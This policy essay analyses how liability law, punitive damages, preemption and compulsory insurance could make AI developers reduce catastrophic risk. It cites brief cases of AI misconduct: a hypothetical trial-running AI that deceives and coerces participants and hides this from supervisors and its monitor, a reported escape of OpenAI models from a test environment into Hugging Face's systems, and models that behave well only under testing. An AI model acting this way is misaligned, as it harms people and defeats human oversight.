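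He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

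That example leaves out one step. A developer deciding whether to deploy such a system doesn't know that a lawsuit will follow. If risky conduct leads to a winnable case only some of the time, the award has to be larger to make up for the times when the developer pays nothing:

extra award = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of a winnable smaller case

Conduct with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $100 million. If such conduct leads to a winnable lawsuit over a smaller harm one time in ten, the extra award in that lawsuit should be $1 billion, so that the developer pays an extra $100 million on average. If one mistake would lead to several lawsuits, the $1 billion should be split among them.

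The developer in this example has two possible precautions. Better training costs $30 million and halves the risk of both the small incidents and the catastrophe. A filter costs $5 million and prevents nine in ten of the small incidents, but doesn't make the catastrophe less likely.

| Developer's choice | Cost | Chance of a winnable case | Expected harm from catastrophe | Expected extra award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
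| Neither precaution | $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Better training | $30 million | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Filter | $5 million | 1% | $100 million | $10 million |

If the award is fixed at $1 billion, better training costs the developer $30 million and cuts its expected awards by $50 million, so it is worth buying. The filter is a much better deal for the developer but helps nobody else. Once the developer has the filter, better training would cut expected awards by only another $5 million, so the developer wouldn't pay for it.

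Weil's remedy is to allow extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The clinical trial qualifies because making the system less deceptive would have protected the participants and everybody else, but an incident that a simple filter would have stopped does not. The condition removes the reward for installing the filter, but it can't make the developer do the better training. Where small and large failures have different causes, no extra damages are available for the catastrophic risk.

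#### Can a jury put a number on it?

In the example, an expert who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 would ask for $10 billion, and one who thought it was 1 in a million would ask for $100 million. Both could be honest and well qualified. Weil replies that any safety policy relies, at least implicitly, on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would be better placed than a regulator because it would have seen how the model failed.

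This is only half convincing. A regulator can require a cheap test for deceptive behavior without choosing between those two estimates, because either would justify the test, whereas a punitive award is proportional to the estimate. Errors would matter less if they averaged out over many cases, but there may be few cases. A developer that expects juries to guess wildly will also spend money on lawyers as well as on safety.

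The US Constitution is a separate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be lawful. In the clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness but could not overrule these decisions, so Weil's proposal also needs the Supreme Court's cooperation.

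Lawsuits also deter less when the award is more than a company can pay. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the same formula would give an award of $100 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest against the developers taking the greatest risks.

#### Hidden incidents and late verdicts

A developer that investigates its models' dangers creates documents that plaintiffs can later use against it. Ramakrishnan thinks this is the deepest flaw in relying on liability, because society depends on developers to discover the risks, and he doubts that any change in the liability rules would fix it. Under strict liability, a developer is at least liable for the original harm whether or not it knew of the danger. But Weil's extra award depends on how dangerous the conduct was, and the best evidence of that would often be the developer's own tests.

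Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm without delay. A company that expected to pay a billion-dollar award after each near miss would have a strong reason to define "incident" narrowly. Mandatory reporting and outside inspectors would help, and Ramakrishnan concludes that such rules are urgently needed, but the government would have to enforce them.

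Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the case settled almost two years later, without a trial. AI models go through several generations in that time. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warned senators that courts, which can only decide the cases in front of them, may respond slowly. Weil accepts this, but says developers respond to the expectation of liability, which a statute can create before anybody is hurt. He would also make insurance compulsory, so that developers pay for risk as soon as they deploy a model. Both measures depend on a legislature acting in time.

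Weil also concedes that his scheme works poorly if small failures are unlikely to come before the large one. If an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave, the courts would have no near miss to punish. The value of his proposal depends more on how likely this is, which lawyers can't settle, than on anything about juries.

### Laws that victims can enforce

A legislature that imposes duties on AI developers must decide who can sue over a breach. Two laws California passed in 2025 differ on this. SB 243, on companion chatbots, lets people injured by a violation sue for damages. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the state attorney general can sue for its penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB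 53, also relies on the state's attorney general.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the law becomes close to voluntary if the attorney general loses interest. SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them. But an attorney general doesn't have to wait for an injury, and a developer that skips the tests it promised may endanger millions of people without harming anyone who could sue. Even if Congress gave every citizen the right to sue over skipped tests, federal courts would dismiss most of the suits, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that plaintiffs must have suffered concrete harm. Private suits are therefore better suited to injuries than to risks, which public enforcement handles better, so they would be a poor replacement for a regulator of catastrophic risk.

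Some laws let both government officials and private parties sue, so they keep working when a few of these enforcers won't act. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of victims sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. State attorneys general alone add some protection, since most are elected and none takes orders from the president.

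Transparency laws and negligence law can support each other. If a developer publishes a safety framework under SB 53 and then ignores it, a family suing for negligence can cite the framework as evidence of what the developer itself thought it should do.

### How legislators can take the remedy away

Judges made most tort law, but legislatures can override it by statute. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American cities sued gun manufacturers over the cost of shootings. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which barred most such suits and ordered courts to dismiss pending ones. The act left a few exceptions, and families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting used one to obtain a $73 million settlement in 2022. But the industry had enough support in Congress to end most of its liability with a single vote in each chamber, and no later Congress has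 restored that liability.

AI developers could get similar but narrower protection. A 2025 Senate bill (text at congress.wiki) would make a developer immune when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer relies on its product and the product makes an error. The developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and keep that information up to date, and it would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, who has much less control over how the model works.

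Preemption can have the same effect even when a bill doesn't mention lawsuits. The Great American AI Act, a June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting" the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI (Rozen, 2026, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*). Developers would instead face federal duties backed by civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

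If Congress preempted state AI laws, a victim could probably still sue for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers. A state statute that made frontier developers strictly liable would be much more likely to be preempted. The wording of the federal law matters a great deal, and changing a single noun could remove the right to sue. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on conflicting state boat-safety "law or regulation" did not block ordinary injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices blocked most suits over devices that federal regulators had approved.

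The Senate has its own drafts:

- In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, which would place a duty of care on developers and preempt some state AI rules but let states protect people more strongly. Its clause preserving other laws may leave plenty of room for general state consumer protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
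- In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a duty of care, a government power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell what would happen to state injury suits.

If a federal duty of care replaced duties that victims can enforce themselves, and only a federal agency could enforce it, developers would be more dependent on the federal government's goodwill and less exposed to legal action by anyone else. This would be true even though a new duty sounds like an expansion of liability.

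### How legislators can widen it

On October 7, 2026, four months after the preemption draft, Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The family in the hospital example would no longer have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

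A more limited bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would impose both criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley presented it as covering reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known, serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc describes the test as whether developers put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is closer to ordinary negligence and would be much better for victims.

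Democrats are preparing liability legislation for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The president could veto it. A veto would be slightly more embarrassing because his officials have praised lawsuits, although they were praising existing liability law. States can also act on their own, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* lists bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI.

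The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as an American developer would be, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

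The directive has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. A hospital could not use it to recover its losses from a cyberattack. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defense could help AI developers, because nobody fully understands their products.

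A companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. It would have helped people bringing ordinary fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure and by presuming causation when a developer had broken AI rules. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It confirmed the withdrawal that October. Businesses, and people whose losses are purely financial, still have to rely on national law.

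The Commission was able to withdraw a proposal on its own, but repealing the Product Liability Directive would require a new Commission proposal and the agreement of a majority in the European Parliament and most member governments. European victims therefore have a remedy that is much harder to override than a White House policy. The directive may also give American users some protection if developers make one version of a model for both markets.

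## Can compulsory insurance make insurers act as safety inspectors?

The usual remedy for a judgment-proof developer is to make it buy insurance. The developer could not operate unless an insurer had agreed to pay for the harm it causes, up to a stated amount. Before agreeing, the insurer would want to know how careful the developer is.

### How a premium can make a precaution worth buying

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm in the coming year. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. If a precaution that removes the risk costs $500 million, society would benefit from it on net, but the developer skips it because it would save only $200 million.

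Now suppose the law requires $60 billion of cover. A fair premium, one that just pays for the expected claims, is 1% of that, or $600 million. If the developer takes the precaution, the fair premium falls to zero. The precaution also saves an expected $200 million by protecting the developer's own $20 billion, which is still at risk because the harm would exceed the cover. The total saving is $800 million, so the precaution is worth buying. In this example, any cover above $30 billion would be enough, even though the possible harm is larger.

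The result depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is $600 million either way, and the developer is back to spending $500 million to save $200 million.

| | Developer's cost without the precaution | Developer's cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200 million | $500 million |
| $60 billion of cover, premium reflects the precaution | $800 million | $500 million |
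| $60 billion of cover, same premium either way | $800 million | $1.1 billion |

For smaller risks, insurance can make a developer less careful than it would be uninsured, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the same company faces a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which it could pay for in full. It would then spend $50 million on a precaution that removed this expected loss of $100 million. But if an insurer will pay the whole $10 billion, at a premium that ignores the precaution, the company has no financial reason to spend the $50 million.

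Insurers have several ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the customer pay the first part of any loss. They can make cover conditional on a precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require logins that need more than a password (multi-factor authentication). They can monitor the customer during the policy and raise the premium if the customer becomes less careful. They can also refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms, but that would leave the victims with nothing, so a compulsory scheme would probably have to restrict such refusals.

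An insurer's strongest tool is to refuse cover. When insurance is compulsory, a developer that no insurer will accept has to stop, whereas it could carry on uninsured if insurance were voluntary.

### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can therefore make an activity safer or more dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes asking two questions. The first is whether the company was taking too little care before it had insurance. If it wasn't, an insurer can at best undo the moral hazard that its own policy creates. The second is whether insurers in that market will put in the effort to make their customers careful. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the research predates the job and the company did not fund it.

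Frontier developers have several reasons to take too little care, and Trout does not think being judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court might award) is the most important. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. They could pay a $20 billion judgment, which is about the most any company has insured commercially, but small developers could not. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhere in between, because they would have had to raise the money from investors who might have been pulling out.

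Competition matters more in this account. Developers are racing for market share, and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to rivals that didn't pay for it. A serious accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned people against nuclear power, so each would like the others to be careful. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which one wins, and it gains from any research that reduces claims across the industry.

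This reasoning applies mainly to disasters that hurt outsiders. If a chatbot gives bad advice, customers may leave, so the developer already has a reason to fix it.

Insurers work harder to prevent losses on larger policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record of preventing losses. Insurers in a crowded market do less, because after one insurer has made a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price.

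The type of liability matters too, since an insurer can reduce claims either by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame. Under negligence, courts compare a company's precautions with what others in the industry do, so a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. That would not work under strict liability. If developers are not liable at all, for example because a law shields them from lawsuits, their insurers have no claims to pay and therefore no financial reason to promote safety. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California working group on frontier AI that insurance would probably not work without liability behind it.

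#### Two kinds of mandate

Trout contrasts two laws that a legislature might pass:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
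| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude the usual catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Self-insurance | Allowed | Not allowed |

The broad mandate would probably achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers in a new market, spend little on studying the risk, and wait to learn about it from claims. The largest companies would comply by using a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive is unlikely to block anything its parent wants to do.

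Under the narrow mandate, a single claim could ruin an insurer, so waiting for claims would be reckless. Few insurers would want the business, though. From conversations with insurers, Trout gathered that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the insured amount, and that cover much above $500 million would be hard to find. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual insurer. If they don't, the government would force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that has to offer the cover. Either body would have a near-monopoly, as he intends. His employer might do better under the broad mandate he argues against, so his job doesn't obviously explain his conclusion.

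The narrow mandate is weak partly because it requires so little cover. In the earlier example, the fair premium for $2 billion of cover is only $20 million, so taking the precaution would save the developer $220 million, far less than it costs. Even if an anxious insurer charged 10% of the insured amount and dropped the charge once the developer took the precaution, the saving would be $400 million.

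Trout suggests that companies' safety efforts hardly change once the possible loss is large enough, so a developer that has done what it can to avoid a $2 billion loss has also done most of what it can to avoid a $100 billion one. That seems plausible for protecting a model against theft, because the same security measures work whether the thief plans to do a little harm or a lot. It is less plausible for an expensive precaution that matters only in the worst disasters, since a $2 billion policy gives nobody much reason to pay for one.

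### Weil's case for insurers as verifiers

Several bills would have private auditors check AI developers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that insurers do the checking instead, because developers would choose and pay the auditors. An insurer has to pay claims if it is too lenient and loses the customer if it is too strict. It could employ the same experts as an auditor. Its money also stays at risk for the length of the policy, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after approving it.

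Customers can't be relied on to demand safety from AI developers, because the people a model hurts may not be customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and therefore little leverage over it. An insurer that expected to pay for such break-ins could have insisted on better containment beforehand.

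Weil has practical answers to the complaint that AI changes too fast to insure. Commercial liability policies usually last a year and cover a company's operations as a whole. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as starting a new frontier training run or deciding to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. It would set the premium from what it can observe in advance, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results, and how widely people use the model. It would charge more for whatever it could not assess, so a developer could lower its premium by letting inspectors see more.

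Weil accepts that the argument is weaker for the largest disasters. An insurer with $5 billion loses no more in a trillion-dollar catastrophe than in a $5 billion one, so it is judgment-proof for damages above $5 billion. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect.

He also expects some protection as a side effect, because better security, containment and monitoring reduce ordinary claims and also make a catastrophe less likely. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since it involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also contribute to a much worse incident. But a developer would also get a lower premium for a filter that stopped only small incidents, a problem Weil's condition on punitive damages is meant to avoid.

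### Boilers, wiring and cars

Insurers have worked as safety inspectors before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, when exploding boilers were a common cause of death in factories and on steamboats, and it sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered. Fire insurers backed a laboratory that began testing electrical equipment in 1894 and later became Underwriters Laboratories. Weil notes that manufacturers now pay for its tests, and that this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product such as a toaster are usually the ones it could injure. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

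*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers some of the credit for a 90% fall over the 20th century in deaths per mile driven. It also gives them some of the credit for the halving of workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable for injured workers. But roads, medicine and machinery improved in the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much insurers contributed.

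Two pollution studies that Trout cites come closer. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. Owners then had to buy private insurance, priced according to the condition of their tanks, and costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds, which pay out if a producer leaves a mess behind. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and pollution fell.

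Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory, and found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths. At the time, insurers had little idea how individual customers drove from day to day. In a more recent study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, according to Trout. The contrast suggests that insurance only improves safety when the insurer can see what its customers do, although drivers who volunteer for monitoring are not typical.

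An AI insurer could monitor its customers more closely than a car insurer, which has too many drivers to send an inspector out with each one. An insurer with four or five frontier developers as customers could afford a team of engineers at each.

Government usually had a part in these successes too. Insurers often developed or spread a precaution, and government then imposed it on companies that had resisted it. In 1905, almost 40 years after insurers began inspecting boilers, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state passed its own boiler law two years later. Insurers founded the main American body that writes fire codes, but CSIS points out that the codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. Car insurers lobbied for a law requiring airbags.

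### Why cyber insurance disappointed

In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from past claims which defenses worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass. Supporters of AI insurance now make the same arguments.

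The cyber insurance market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little to improve security. Daniel Schwarcz is a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff has written a history of cyber insurance. They found that insurers mostly relied on questionnaires to assess companies' security. A company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it had set up the encryption badly. Since insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same as before.

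Insurers were also short of data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and hackers changed their methods whenever defenses improved. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same pair, says that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. It adds that brokers and clients pressed insurers who wanted closer inspections to keep them light, because customers could switch to a less demanding competitor.

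Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. They supplied lawyers to manage the response to a break-in, and the lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. This reduced the customer's liability but did not make another attack less likely.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on a few basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein 2025) also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. His earlier paper reports that in 2017, the year of the huge NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, they paid out only about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium.

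That shows that insurers can protect themselves, but not that they protect anyone else. Trout argues, though, that even a crude premium does some good. If a developer pays more as its operations grow, regardless of its precautions, it at least has a reason to grow more slowly.

Suppose the dangerous model in the earlier example would earn its developer $700 million before counting any risk. Without insurance, the developer releases it without the $500 million precaution, because the risk costs the developer only $200 million. A crude premium of $600 million raises the total cost to $800 million, so the developer abandons the model. If the premium reflected the precaution, the developer would pay for the precaution, release a safe model and keep $200 million. Crude pricing therefore prevents the disaster, but it also stops the release of a model that could have been safe and profitable.

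Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go worse than cyber insurance, because the risks are newer and experts don't agree on how to make AI models safe. Cyber insurers could require multi-factor authentication because everyone knew what it was and roughly what it prevented. AI insurers have no comparable safeguard to require against a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. The narrow mandate would have the same problem, however many engineers the insurer employed. Both sides acknowledge that regulators have it too.

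### Insurers are backing away from AI

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it, so they generally cover AI by default. But CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, the technology publication The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

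The exclusions can be sweeping. One that the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because a plaintiff said that AI was involved. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and by July the company that writes it was drafting another exclusion for AI agents. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described an industry preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered. Insurers may not use every exclusion they get approved, however. AIG obtained permission but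 said it had no plans to act on it.

A few specialists sell insurance for AI. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The German company Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These policies are mostly for businesses worried about errors and lawsuits, and are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

The leading developers can't get much more. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. That is 15% of the minimum in the narrow mandate and 0.5% of the $60 billion in the earlier example. Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case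 AI disaster could be too big*).

Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. One house fire doesn't cause another across the country, so premiums from thousands of homes can pay for the few that burn. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI or whether they take the precautions they claim to.

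CSIS describes this retreat as regulation by withdrawal. Insurers are discouraging the use of AI without saying what would make it safe enough to cover. The pressure also falls on businesses that use AI, while anyone worried about catastrophes would want it to fall on developers. Developers' standard contracts cap most of their liability to a business customer at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, so the customer bears most of the loss when something goes wrong.

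Riedenstein is more hopeful, and expects businesses that can't insure AI to demand clearer safety standards from the companies that make it. Such demands could well reduce errors that hurt those businesses. They are much less likely to produce better safeguards against biological weapons, because a bank that uses a chatbot for customer service loses nothing extra if the same model helps a terrorist.

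### What government would still have to do

Insurers already sell voluntary cover, but in small amounts and for ordinary failures. Cover for catastrophes would need a law, because a developer with too few assets to pay the damages has no reason to insure against them. Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which already calls for licensed private auditors.

A state could also act alone. States regulate insurance in the United States, and since 1945 the McCarran-Ferguson Act has protected their insurance laws from most federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance. State commissioners, who don't work for the president, would therefore oversee an AI insurer. But a state law requiring AI developers to buy insurance might not count as an insurance law, in which case a federal preemption bill could still override it.

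Checking that a handful of developers have insurance would be easy, and private companies could help. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance. When the United States and its allies cut Iran off from that insurance in 2012, its oil exports collapsed, as CSIS recounts. A law could similarly bar cloud computing companies from serving frontier developers without insurance.

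Officials would have to make sure that insurers could pay. Suppose an insurer with only $3 billion sells the $60 billion policy from the earlier example. It can lose at most $3 billion, so its expected loss from the 1% risk is $30 million, and it can profit by charging $100 million for a policy that should cost $600 million. The developer's total cost without the precaution is then only $300 million, so it skips the precaution again. This is a clear case of relocation, because the insurer is now the judgment-proof company and the outcome depends on whether officials supervise it properly.

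Weil says government could do this without AI expertise, since it would only set the minimum cover and apply the usual rules on solvency and conduct. That is too optimistic, because a regulator can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how much it might lose in one event, and for AI this depends on what the models can do. Legislators would also have to decide the minimum amount, which developers need cover and which risks insurers can't exclude. Still, this would take fewer decisions than ruling on every new model, and officials could make most of them calmly and in advance.

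They would also need to collect information about AI accidents. CSIS wants a federal database of incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff want to require companies to report them. The two disagree about how much insurers can achieve, but neither expects insurers to gather this information without help.

Compulsory insurance would face its hardest test if no insurer would cover a leading developer. Weil says the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. Trout thinks stopping AI development for lack of insurance would achieve little of value, so he would have the government force insurers to offer cover. That would avoid a shutdown, but it would also take away insurers' strongest tool, the power to refuse. Without forced cover, the commitment problem would return, because a government afraid of falling behind China would be tempted to suspend the insurance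 requirement.

#### Minimums that nobody raises

A government can also weaken compulsory insurance by failing to raise the required minimum as prices rise. In 1980 Congress required interstate trucking companies to carry insurance. The minimum for ordinary freight has been $750,000 since 1985, and by 2025 inflation had cut its real value by about two-thirds.

The law stayed in force, but attempts to raise the minimum failed. The Department of Transportation could have raised it without a new statute. In 2014 its trucking safety agency concluded that the minimum no longer covered the cost of some crashes and started work on an increase, but it gave up in 2017, saying it lacked the data. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2020 and 2021 that would have raised the minimum to $2 million, but neither increase became law. Small trucking companies, which would have faced higher premiums,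 opposed the change throughout. Future crash victims didn't lobby for it because they couldn't know they would be victims.

California left its minimum for car insurance unchanged for even longer. Drivers needed only $15,000 of cover for injury to one person from 1967 until 2025, when the figure doubled. The law that raised it also includes another increase in 2035.

A fixed dollar minimum for AI would become outdated much faster. By Trout's figures, OpenAI's revenue grew about 18-fold between 2022 and 2024, from $200 million to $3.7 billion. A minimum set in dollars in 2022 would have been tiny relative to the company's revenue two years later. If the law had instead set the minimum as a share of revenue, the required cover would have risen with revenue without another vote, and OpenAI would have had to persuade Congress to change the rule if it wanted a lower minimum.

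## What happens when a disaster costs more than insurers can pay?

Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses these figures to suggest how much harm could result if someone used an AI model to sabotage infrastructure or spread a virus. The roughly $20 billion that one company can insure commercially would cover only a fraction of either loss. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, but that money also has to cover claims on every home, car and factory they insure.

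*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that one of the classical conditions for insuring a risk is a limit on the maximum possible loss. Insurers create that limit with policy caps and exclusions, so the uncovered harm falls on the developer, which can't pay for it, or on the victims. One flawed model can also cause losses for many policyholders at once, and the worst disasters might leave no court to order anyone to pay.

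Insurers may also withdraw cover after a first disaster. Before September 11, 2001, they generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event, and they then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

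American nuclear power has had a system for tail losses since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Electric utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system now works:

1. Each plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell.
2. If an accident does more harm than that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this provides $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion.
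3. The industry's liability ends there. Congress would decide whether to pay victims any more, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the third layer as the government's. This overstates the government's commitment, since the act guarantees victims only that Congress will consider the matter.

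In exchange for the cap, operators accept liability for all the damages that courts award to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defenses. The system needs little action from Congress between disasters. Congress last renewed it in 2024, allowing it to cover new reactors until December 31, 2065, and reactors already in the system stay in it for as long as they operate. The shared charges also rise with inflation every five years, so they keep their value, unlike the insurance minimum for truckers.

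No American accident has yet needed the second layer. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the agency that licenses reactors. Damages to the public from Fukushima have exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Victims might also wait years for the money, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, and collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

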